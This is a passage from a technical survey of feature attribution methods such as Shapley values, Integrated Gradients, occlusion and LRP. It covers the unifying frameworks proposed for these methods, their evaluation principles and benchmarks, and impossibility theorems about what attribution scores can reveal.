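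A function f can be split into a constant and pure interactions in only one way. At the masked input x_T, every part whose subset is not inside T is zero. With all features masked, only the constant remains, so it must be f(b). With only feature i kept, the constant and the part for i remain, so that part must be f(x_{i}) − f(b). The part for a pair i, j must then be f(x_{i,j}) minus the constant and the two single-feature parts, and so on up to the full set. f must be defined at every point in the box but need not be differentiable, so the argument covers ReLU networks and decision trees.

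Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also derive the synergy functions from four axioms for scoring subsets:

- The scores satisfy completeness.
- A set scores zero if it contains a feature that never affects the output.
- If a set scores zero for one function, adding that function to another leaves the set's score unchanged.
- A set scores zero if varying its features has no effect while all the others stay at their baseline values.

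The last axiom treats a feature at its baseline value as absent. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn accept that some models may have no baseline that represents absence, and that baseline methods may be unsuitable for those models.

### The monomial theorem

The Shapley value depends only on each synergy function's value at the input, but Integrated Gradients also depends on the function's shape. For gradient-based methods, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn therefore break synergy functions down into monomials, which are products of powers such as (x₁ − b₁)²·(x₂ − b₂).

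Their theorem covers linear methods whose scores for longer and longer Taylor polynomials of f approach their scores for f. Such a method's scores for monomials determine its scores for every analytic function, meaning a function that equals its Taylor series near each point. This is because a Taylor polynomial is a weighted sum of monomials, so linearity gives its scores, and the limit gives the scores for f. Integrated Gradients is therefore the only such method that divides every monomial among its features in proportion to their powers. The theorem doesn't assume completeness, so it also applies to Gradient×Input with a zero baseline, which gives feature i a score of κ_i times each monomial.

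The proof wrongly assumes that an analytic function's Taylor series around the baseline converges throughout the box. The sigmoid, for example, is analytic everywhere, but its series around 0 diverges when the input is more than π from 0. A stronger continuity condition fixes the proof by requiring the scores to converge whenever a sequence of functions and their slopes converge uniformly. The scores of monomials then still determine the scores of any smooth function, because polynomials can approximate the function and its slopes on a box. These polynomials need not be Taylor polynomials, though, so the scores are no longer shares of f's own Taylor terms.

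Integrated Gradients can also be written in the shared form without Taylor terms. Because it is linear, its score for f is the sum of its scores for the synergy functions. This works for any function on which Integrated Gradients works, but it gives no rule for predicting a feature's share of an interaction, so that share has to be computed again for each function and input.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn leave out Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, because neither uses a baseline. They leave out LRP and Deconvnet because these aren't designed to satisfy completeness. They also exclude methods whose scores depend on a network's internal structure, such as DeepLIFT. Subtracting the baseline's attributions or rescaling the scores might make some of these methods fit, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn do not analyse methods that need such adjustments.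 Deng and colleagues cover Grad-CAM and LRP, but only by replacing the network with a linear model or restricting the analysis to one layer.

### Three ways to fill in an absent feature

Statisticians have long split functions into single-feature and interaction effects with functional analysis of variance, or functional ANOVA. It averages the output over some features, then subtracts the effects of smaller sets. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, use it to compare three ways of representing absent features:

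- **Baseline:** set them to fixed values.
- **Marginal:** average the output over the values they take in the data, whatever the present features are.
- **Conditional:** average over the values they tend to take when the present features have their actual values.

The same alternating sum then turns the outputs into effects. The baseline version gives the synergy functions, and Fumagalli and colleagues prove that these equal ψ(i) and J(S) when the Taylor series represents the model.

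The three versions can disagree completely, as they do for f = x₁x₂ at the input (2,1) when both features are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of ½. The average of x₁x₂ over the data is then ½. Given the value of one feature, the expected value of the other is half that value.

| Absent features | Constant | Effect of 1 | Effect of 2 | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
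| Baseline (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Marginal | ½ | −½ | −½ | 5/2 |
| Conditional | ½ | 3/2 | 0 | 0 |

Every row adds up to the output of 2. In the conditional row, the expected value of x₂ given x₁ = 2 is 1. The expected output is therefore already 2, so feature 1 gets the whole rise from ½ to 2, and also fixing x₂ at its actual value of 1 adds nothing. In the marginal row, x₂ averages 0 whatever x₁ is, so fixing x₁ at 2 lowers the average output from ½ to 0.

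The marginal and conditional versions agree when the features are independent. If the model is also linear in each feature separately, as x₁x₂ is, both match the baseline version with the baseline at the mean.

Marginal averaging can combine values that rarely occur together, so it may test the model on inputs unlike any in its training data. Conditional averaging avoids this but gives credit to features that don't affect the model's output. For f = x₁ with the same correlation, feature 2 has an effect of x₂/2 and the pair has an interaction of −x₂/2. The Shapley value of feature 2 is therefore x₂/4, although changing x₂ never changes the output. Fumagalli and colleagues found the same problem in an experiment with four features, one of which had no influence on the model. When the correlations between features were 0.9, that feature's conditional effect was as large as those of the other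 three.

Marginal effects are baseline effects averaged over baselines drawn from the data, so they are the effects that Expected Gradients divides among the features. Weights by degree therefore also apply to marginal averaging, but not to conditional averaging, because there the distribution used for the absent features depends on which features are present.

### Pure, partial and full effects

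Once the absent features have been filled in, a method must still decide how much of each interaction to count. Fumagalli and colleagues distinguish three options for a single feature. The pure effect is the change when the feature is added to an input with all features absent, so it contains no interactions. The full effect is the change when the feature is removed from the complete input, so it contains every interaction involving the feature. The partial effect is the Shapley value, which contains an equal share of each. With a zero baseline, the running example gives:

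| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Partial (Shapley value) | 6 | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| Full (Occlusion-1) | 9 | 7 | 2 | 18 |

Occlusion-patch computes the full effect of a group of features. Prediction Difference in its original form computes a full effect using conditional averaging, so this account doesn't need the shared baseline value that Deng and colleagues assumed.

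The choice between pure, partial and full effects matters less when the conditional average already reflects the relationship between features. For f = x₁x₂ at (2,1), the three effects of feature 1 are 0, 1 and 2 with the zero baseline, and −½, ¾ and 2 with marginal averaging. With conditional averaging, all three are 3/2.

If a feature's pure and full effects differ, the feature takes part in interactions. Fumagalli and colleagues gave a model trained on film reviews the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The model gave it a sentiment score of 0.81 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.54 when every word was masked. The word "but" lowered the score on its own, yet its partial and full effects were positive. It had strong positive interactions with "bad" and "enjoyable", which makes sense for a word that reverses a criticism.

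The three categories are less precise for gradient-based methods. Fumagalli and colleagues call Gradient×Input "more than full" because it multiplies terms by their powers, but terms of opposite sign can make its score smaller than the full effect. They classify LRP-ε as a pure effect in each layer, although it gives the same scores as Gradient×Input on ReLU networks. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value are both partial, although they divide interactions differently.

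*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) uses the categories to explain why methods disagree. If two methods fill in absent features the same way, the difference between their scores for a feature is a weighted sum of the interactions involving that feature. In the running example, Occlusion-1 and the Shapley value differ by 3 for feature 1, which is half the interaction effect of 6. This theorem doesn't cover the gap between Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value, because the only partial effect it includes is the Shapley value.

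GRANITE divides the inputs into regions where methods agree more closely. Suppose a model contains the term 3x₁x₂, where x₁ has mean 0 and x₂ is independently −1 or 1 with equal probability. Over all the data, the pure effect of x₁ is 0 and its full effect is 3x₁x₂. Splitting the data on x₂ makes both effects 3x₁ in the region where x₂ = 1 and −3x₁ in the region where x₂ = −1. However, x₂ is constant within each region, so it scores zero there and its influence appears only in the definition of the regions.

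### Scores for interactions

The full set of synergy functions shows which features act together, but it has up to 2ⁿ entries, so many methods score only single features and pairs.

Despite its name, the Shapley–Taylor index doesn't require a Taylor series. It leaves single-feature and pair effects as they are and divides each larger interaction equally among the pairs inside it. In the study-room function, the book keeps its own effect of 3, and each of the three pairs gets ⅔ from the interaction of 2. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's Sum of Powers divides larger interactions in proportion to the sum of each pair's exponents. It splits x₁²x₂x₃ into ⅜ for each pair that contains feature 1 and ¼ for the pair {2,3}, whereas Shapley–Taylor gives each pair ⅓.

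Another approach is to apply an attribution method to its own output. Butler and colleagues treat a feature's Integrated Gradients score as a function of the input and apply Integrated Gradients to that function. This yields a score for each ordered pair of features, and summing these over the second feature recovers the original scores. The pairwise scores match those of an earlier method, Integrated Hessians, but repeating the step gives scores for groups of three or more features.

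Lundstrom and Razaviyayn had already noticed that this procedure mixes interactions into single-feature scores. In the running example, the Integrated Gradients score of feature 1, as a function, is 3x₁ + 4x₁²x₂. The second term depends on x₁ as well as x₂, so the second application assigns ⅔ of it to feature 1 alone. Feature 3 scores 2 under all the methods below, and the other scores are:

| Method | Feature 1 alone | Feature 2 alone | Pair |
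|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value applied twice | 9/2 | 5/2 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients applied twice | 17/3 | 5/3 | 8/3 |
| Shapley–Taylor or Sum of Powers | 3 | 1 | 6 |

Butler and colleagues tested their approach on 500 noisy samples from a known function that included the term 3x₁x₂x₃. They fitted a model and recovered the right groups of interacting features. But x₁ gets a ninth of that term as a single-feature score, even though it has no effect of its own in this function when measured from a zero baseline. Comparing the results with reference scores couldn't reveal this error because the reference scores, which they calculated from the known function, contain it too.

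Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, trace the leak to varying both features at once. They instead hold feature i at its actual value and treat its attribution score as the payoff of a game among the other features. The Shapley value of feature j in this game is its influence on the score of i. In the running example, feature 1 has an Integrated Gradients score of 3 when it is the only feature present, and adding feature 2 raises the score to 7, so the influence of feature 2 on feature 1 is 4. The influence of feature 1 on feature 2 is 2. The two influences add up to the whole interaction of 6, which matches Sum of Powers. If the attribution scores are Shapley values instead, each influence is 3, and the two add up to the Shapley–Taylor score.

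The first example is a small transformer that adds integers. Integrated Hessians gave a minus sign a nonzero score of its own, but that score should be zero when the number after the sign is unknown.

The procedure works with any attribution method, but it separates interactions from the score that method gives a feature on its own, which may differ from the single-feature effect. With Gradient×Input, feature 2 of the running example scores 2 when it is the only feature present, although its single-feature effect is 1. This difference doesn't appear in Baniecki and colleagues' example, x₁ + x₁x₂², because its single-feature effect is linear.

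### Comparison with the Taylor form

In *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, Gevaert and Saeys (2024) give the broadest account of methods that remove features. They describe a method by the aspect of the model it explains, how it removes features and how it combines the results. Removal can mean retraining the model without the features, which the three versions of functional ANOVA above don't include. Gevaert and Saeys prove that every valid additive decomposition corresponds to some way of removing features. They list 26 existing methods that fit their account, none of them gradient-based.

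*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) keeps linearity but drops completeness and the baseline. It builds a model from functions that equal 1 inside a small box and 0 outside it, chooses attributions for these functions, and adds up the attributions. It also shows that if a method is linear, and small changes in a continuous model's outputs cause only small changes in the method's scores, then every score is a weighted integral of the model's outputs. For Occlusion-1, the weights are 1 at the input and −1 at the input with feature i masked.

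Integrated Gradients does not meet the second condition. The function sin(n²(x₁ − x₂))/n never exceeds 1/n in size, so adding it to a model barely changes the outputs when n is large. But with baseline (0,0) and input (1,1), it adds n to feature 1's score and subtracts n from feature 2's. Therefore, no account based only on nearby outputs can reproduce Integrated Gradients for every model.

| Account | What it assumes | What it covers | Weights by degree |
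|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor form of Deng and colleagues | A series that converges at the points the method uses | Fourteen methods, some under extra conditions | Needed for Integrated Gradients and similar methods |
| Synergy functions of Lundstrom and Razaviyayn | An output at every masked input; smoothness for the monomial theorem | Baseline methods with completeness that don't depend on network structure | Needed only for gradient-based methods |
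| Functional ANOVA of Fumagalli and colleagues | A baseline or a distribution for absent features | Removal methods exactly; gradient-based methods by category | Not needed for removal methods |
| Removal account of Gevaert and Saeys | A rule for removing features | Removal methods, including those that retrain the model | Not needed |
| Integrals of Taimeskhanov and Garreau | A continuous model and a linear, stable method | Occlusion-1 and the Shapley value, but not Integrated Gradients | Not needed |

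## What the methods share and how far they can be ranked

All fourteen methods distribute the same effects among features, but the claim that they fit one form is much stronger for some than for others. The table lists their allocation weights, measured from the baseline. Unless otherwise noted, each single-feature effect goes entirely to its own feature. The last column gives the scores of features 1, 2 and 3 in the running example.

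| Method | What feature i receives | Where the fit is exact | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | An equal share of each interaction it takes part in | Any function | 6, 4, 2 |
| Occlusion-1 | All of each interaction it takes part in | Any function | 9, 7, 2 |
| Occlusion-patch | All of every effect that involves its patch | Any function | 11, 7, 11 (patches {1,3} and {2}) |
| Prediction Difference | As Occlusion-1, averaged over baselines | Any function, if it replaces one feature at a time and averages plain differences | 9, 7, 2 (replacement always 0) |
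| Integrated Gradients | κ_i/(κ₁ + … + κ_n) of each Taylor term | Series converges along the line | 7, 3, 2 |
| Expected Gradients | The same, averaged over baselines | The same, for every baseline | 7, 3, 2 (baseline always 0) |
| Gradient×Input | κ_i times each Taylor term | Zero baseline, series converges around the input | 15, 8, 2 |
| LRP-ε | Its first-order term at the input | ReLU units, negligible ε | 7, 3, 2 or 6, 4, 2 |
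| Grad-CAM | The first-order term of an activation | A linear stand-in for the network, before the final ReLU | – |
| DeepLIFT Rescale | As Integrated Gradients | One unit, or one nonlinear layer | 7, 3, 2 or 6, 4, 2 |
| DeepSHAP | As the Shapley value | One unit, or one nonlinear layer, with exact Shapley values | 6, 4, 2 |
| DeepLIFT RevealCancel | A share by degree within its sign group, after the two groups halve each mixed term | One unit | 7, 3, 2 or 6, 4, 2 |
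| Deep Taylor | If positive, a share by degree among positive inputs, plus part of the negative inputs' effects; otherwise nothing | One unit with zero output at the baseline | 5.4, 6, 0.6 or 6, 4.7, 1.3 |
| LRP-αβ | α times Deep Taylor's share if positive, −β times the mirrored share if negative | As Deep Taylor | – |

Where a row has two lists of scores, the first is for the network built from cubes and the second is for the network built from squares. Neither network uses ReLU units, so the theorem about LRP-ε does not apply to them, and LRP-ε matches Rescale instead of Gradient×Input.

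In the network of cubes, the output unit adds positive contributions of 3, 1, 2, 32 and 4 and negative contributions of −27 and −3, which gives an output of 12. Deep Taylor divides this output among the positive contributions, which add up to 42, so each receives 2/7 of its value. Feature 3 therefore scores 4/7, although it raises the output by 2 and does not interact with any other feature.

### Weights chosen in advance

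The shared form barely restricts the scores if the weights can be anything. Any list of scores fits it as long as at least one effect is not zero. In the running example, the interaction effect is 6, so weights of 100/6, −50/6 and 7/6 on that effect, and zero on all the others, give the arbitrary scores 100, −50 and 7. Three features have seven possible effects, so there are 21 weights to choose and only three scores to match.

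Even if each effect must be divided only among the features involved, with shares that add up to 1, every list of scores that satisfies completeness is still possible when the interaction among all the features is not zero. The shares of that interaction can be chosen to make up any difference between the features' other effects and the desired scores. In the study-room function, for example, the desk can get the whole output of 5 while the book and lamp get nothing. The book's own effect of 3 is cancelled by giving it −3/2 of the interaction effect of 2. The desk gets 5/2 of the interaction effect, which is 5, and the lamp gets none of it, so the shares add up to 1.

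Banning negative weights would rule out the desk's score of 5, because the book would have to score at least 3. But it would also rule out Integrated Gradients, which sometimes gives a feature a negative share.

The alternative is a rule that fixes the weights in advance. For the Shapley value and Occlusion-1, the weights depend only on the subset, so the eight masked outputs of the running example are enough to predict both lists of scores. If the weights of the features in a subset may depend only on its size, features outside it get nothing, and the shares add up to 1, then the features in the subset must share the effect equally.

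Rules based on degrees leave more freedom in how to divide an interaction. Integrated Gradients divides 6x₁²x₂ in the ratio of the powers, 2:1. A rule that used the squares of the powers would divide it 4:1 and give scores of 7.8, 2.2 and 2. That rule is as definite as the one for Integrated Gradients, and the shared form gives no reason to prefer either.

### The three principles

In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, Deng and colleagues say that their principles allow a direct and fair comparison of the methods. The 2023 version defines the principles as follows:

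- **Low approximation error:** the scores cover almost all the Taylor terms and leave a negligible remainder.
- **No allocation to unrelated features:** a single-feature effect goes only to its own feature, and an interaction effect only to the features involved.
- **Complete allocation:** the shares of each effect add up to the whole effect.

Their verdicts are:

| Verdict | Methods |
|---|---|
| Pass all three | Shapley value, Integrated Gradients, Expected Gradients, DeepLIFT Rescale, DeepLIFT RevealCancel, DeepSHAP |
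| Fail low approximation error | Gradient×Input, LRP-ε, Grad-CAM |
| Fail no unrelated allocation | LRP-αβ, Deep Taylor |
| Fail complete allocation | Occlusion-1, Prediction Difference |
| Fail both of the last two | Occlusion-patch |

That makes eight failures, but the SJTU XAI Lab's page for the journal version gives the number as seven. One verdict may have changed before publication, or the page's figure may include only the seven methods that fail exactly one principle.

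The first and third principles overlap. A method that ignores a Taylor term allocates none of it, so the term's shares add up to zero instead of the whole term. By the printed definition, Gradient×Input, LRP-ε and Grad-CAM should fail complete allocation too, yet they are listed as satisfying it in the 2023 table. If the series converges and a method allocates every term completely, no remainder is left, so the first principle is redundant.

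For methods that work on the whole function, the verdicts mostly match those of the older completeness test. However, the second principle also rules out some attributions that satisfy completeness. In the running example, giving each feature 4 points would satisfy completeness, but 2 of feature 3's points would come from effects that do not involve it.

The verdicts on the backward methods hold for single units but can fail for whole networks. For example, suppose a network computes 6x₁²x₂ with squares, subtracts the same term computed with cubes, and adds 2x₃, so its output is always 2x₃. At (1,1,1) with a zero baseline, Rescale gives features 1 and 2 scores of 3 and 3 in the squares part and 4 and 2 in the cubes part. The network's scores for the three features are therefore −1, 1 and 2. RevealCancel gives the same scores. Both methods pass all three principles in the 2023 table, but here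 they allocate part of feature 3's effect to features 1 and 2, which never affect the output.

The principles also don't provide a way to rank the methods that satisfy them. Any division of the 6 between features 1 and 2 satisfies all three, including the 4:1 rule and a rule that gives everything to whichever feature comes first in the spreadsheet. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a method can satisfy all three without being ideal, and that the right choice depends on the task. *TaylorPODA* (Tang, Esnaola and colleagues, 2025) builds on the same Taylor terms but proposes its own postulates for allocating them: precision, federation and zero-discrepancy.

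### How the verdicts changed

The first version, which covered seven methods, also had three principles. Deng and colleagues required a low approximation error, which they compared to completeness, a correct assignment of the Taylor terms, and an unbiased baseline. For the methods that both versions cover, the verdicts differ considerably:

| Method | First version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | Fails all three | Fails only low error |
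| Occlusion-1 | Partly meets correct assignment, fails the others | Fails only complete allocation |
| Occlusion-patch | As Occlusion-1 | Passes only low error |
| LRP-ε | Passes only low error | Fails only low error |
| DeepLIFT Rescale | Passes only low error | Passes all three |
| Integrated Gradients | Fails only unbiased baseline | Passes all three |
| Expected Gradients | Passes all three | Passes all three |

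Deng and colleagues' assessments of Occlusion-1, Rescale and LRP-ε changed although the methods stayed the same. They first found that Occlusion-1 missed the interactions, then that it counted them repeatedly, because they had moved the expansion point. Their assessment of Rescale improved because they described its shares of the higher-order terms differently. Their verdict on LRP-ε reversed when they analysed it only with ReLU units. In each case they applied the principles to a formula for the scores, and the same scores can have several formulas.

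Occlusion-1 and Gradient×Input fail with either expansion point, while the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients pass with both. The reasons for these results can change with the expansion point.

The 2023 version drops the unbiased baseline and splits correct assignment into two principles, so there are still three. The dropped principle required a baseline equally far from the input in every feature. Shifting every pixel by the same amount would meet that requirement, but Deng and colleagues noted that such a shift usually barely changes the output, which leaves little to explain. However, the dropped principle was the only one that distinguished Expected Gradients from Integrated Gradients. Without it, a method can satisfy all three principles while using a black baseline, which gives a black dog's pixels no credit.

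### The benchmark evidence

Deng and colleagues also checked whether methods that satisfy more principles do better on two existing benchmarks. The first, infidelity, measures how well the scores predict the effect of changing the input. If p is the list of changes to the pixels, infidelity is the average of

(Σ p_i·a_i − [f(x) − f(x − p)])²

over many random choices of p, so lower is better. They removed squares from handwritten digits in the MNIST collection. The first version tested a fully connected network and two convolutional ones, with sigmoid or softplus units, and the 2023 version tested one sigmoid network of each type.

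In both versions, methods that satisfied more principles tended to have lower infidelity. Deng and colleagues plotted these results without listing the values, but they do give numbers for a related comparison. Adding second-order Taylor terms to scores based only on first-order terms lowered infidelity from 0.48 to 0.27 on the sigmoid convolutional network, and from 0.84 to 0.75 on the softplus one. This supports including more terms, but it doesn't test how a method should divide them among features.

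The ranking by infidelity also depends on how much of the input the test removes. In the running example every feature has the value 1, so the formula compares the summed scores of the removed features with the fall in output. The average squared errors are:

| Features removed | Occlusion-1 | Shapley value | Integrated Gradients | Gradient×Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 6 | 6.7 | 12.3 |
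| Two | 12 | 6 | 6.7 | 68.7 |
| All three | 36 | 0 | 0 | 169 |

Occlusion-1 gets a perfect infidelity score when the test removes one feature, because its attributions measure the effect of that removal. When the test removes all features, Occlusion-1 does worse than both methods that satisfy completeness. An infidelity score therefore partly reflects how closely the test resembles the method.

The formula as printed also gives odd results for grey pixels. For a linear model with coefficient w, a pixel of brightness ½ and a black baseline, the Integrated Gradients score is w/2, which is exactly how much the output falls when the pixel turns black. The formula multiplies this score by the brightness change of ½ a second time, so it predicts a fall of w/4. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, which limits the error.

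The second benchmark uses ImageNet photographs in which people have drawn a box around the object. If the box contains m pixels, the test measures the fraction of the m highest-scoring pixels that lie inside it. Deng and colleagues used only images whose box covers less than 33% of the picture, so random scores would get less than 33% on average. They tested VGG16, VGG19 and ResNet18 in the first version and only the two VGG networks in the 2023 version, where methods that satisfied all three principles did "a bit better on average".

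By the 2023 verdicts, one method satisfies a single principle, seven satisfy two and six satisfy all three. Any trend across these counts therefore mostly compares the methods that satisfy two principles with those that satisfy three, and these groups differ in much besides the principles. Deng and colleagues add that the network may not use the part of the image where people see the object. If a network recognises boats by the water, its heatmap should highlight the water, and that heatmap would do badly on this test. They also warn that a method can do well on either benchmark without being faithful.

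### The impossibility theorems

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues ask whether attribution scores can answer practical questions about a model, such as whether raising a rejected loan applicant's credit score would raise their chance of approval.

The main theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness and are linear in a narrower sense than usual. This sense requires that, if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

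A method meets both conditions if it satisfies the last two of Deng and colleagues' principles for every function. Complete allocation makes the scores add up, and in a model without interactions each feature receives exactly its single-feature effect. The theorem therefore covers the Shapley value, Integrated Gradients and Expected Gradients, which fare well under the principles.

Two models with a single feature show the problem when the baseline is 0 and the input is 1. The first is f(x) = x. The second rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1.1 at x = 0.9, then falls with slope −1. Both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires a score of 1 for the feature in each model. The score therefore can't distinguish the two models, even though raising the feature slightly above 1 increases the first model's output and decreases the second's.

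Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to any two kinds of behaviour near the input. They keep the model fixed in that neighbourhood and change it further away, near the baseline, until the score reaches the value they want. The construction needs baseline values outside the neighbourhood and a class of models that includes piecewise linear functions, which ReLU networks of reasonable size can represent.

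The theorem limits how well a user can test which of two behaviours a model has by looking only at the scores. For each behaviour, the worst case is the model on which the user is least likely to be right. The user's probabilities of being right in these two cases add up to at most 1, which a coin flip already achieves.

A method that fails the principles can still be unable to tell models apart. Occlusion-1 isn't complete, but it also gives both models above a score of 1. The gradient distinguishes them, with slopes of 1 and −1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for sufficiently small changes, the gradient always detects whether the output is sensitive to a feature, while complete and linear methods can do no better than guessing at the same task. The gradient has no such guarantee for larger changes.

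They also look for failures that are not worst cases, using models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution and the input at x = 1. They report that a complete and linear score has a different sign from the slope in 25% to 50% of these models, but the printed conditions don't quite guarantee this. Those conditions require the average of xⁿ over the baselines to lie between ½ and 1, yet with n = 2 and a single baseline of 0.866, the signs differ in only about 1% of the models. The result does hold if the baseline values also average zero.

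Their experiments used eight tabular and image datasets. For each one they trained 10 networks from different random starts, explained 20 test examples, and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP (a family of Shapley-based methods) and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing at choosing the direction in which to change a feature and at detecting whether the output was sensitive to it. On simple tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better. On images every method was close to guessing, so the image results are weak evidence against complete and linear methods in particular. Changing one pixel by 10% may be too small a change for any of these scores to capture.

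### What the theorems leave open

The theorem's reliance on the worst case is the easiest part to question, because training may rarely produce the models in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that the structure of the data or the training algorithm could make scores more informative than the theorem guarantees, though their experiments suggest that this didn't help much on the networks they trained. The theorem also doesn't rule out good results on restricted classes of models. On a linear model, for instance, the sign of a score together with the direction of the feature's change from its baseline gives the sign of the slope.

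A more basic reply is that these methods were built to compare the input with a baseline, not to predict the effects of small changes to the input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* similarly argues that every attribution depends on assumptions. It traces disagreements between methods to five choices: how to represent absent features, what to compare the input with, which path to follow between them, which perturbations to use, and what quantity to pass back through the network. On this view, a correct Shapley value can still be the wrong number to give a loan applicant.

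That defence works only if users interpret a score as what it measures, and Bilodeau and colleagues show that they often don't. They cite a study of clinical trials that treated Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival, but opposing effects can also cancel to give a score near zero. They recommend defining the question first and then running the model on the inputs needed to answer it. For example, two runs are enough to find how the output changes when one feature is set to its baseline, and the difference between the two outputs is the Occlusion-1 score.

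The theorem limits what users can infer from the scores of methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, but some later work overstates it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* presents it as a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

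Caraker and colleagues prove a different limit, which concerns rankings of features by their overall importance in a model. They call a ranking faithful if it reflects the model, stable if it survives retraining, and complete if it puts every pair of features in order. Completeness in this sense is unrelated to scores adding up. No ranking can have all three properties when two features are strongly correlated and equally useful, because training can produce one good model that relies more on the first feature and another that relies more on the second. A complete ranking that is faithful to each model must then change between them, so it isn't stable. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a formal verification language.

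In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed unstable rankings. They recommend averaging importance scores over many trained models, at least 25 for a flip rate below 1%, and reporting interchangeable features as tied. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) shows that redundant features also cause problems for exact Shapley explanations, which generally violate a reliability axiom for cases where one feature is derived from another. These explanations satisfy three other axioms only under restrictive assumptions, such as a smooth model.

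Better allocation weights would not remove the instability that Caraker and colleagues describe, because the models themselves differ. In their example, a lender's model uses income and the debt-to-income ratio. After the model is retrained on the same data with a different random seed, the main reason given for a refusal can switch from one to the other, even if each explanation correctly describes the model that produced it.
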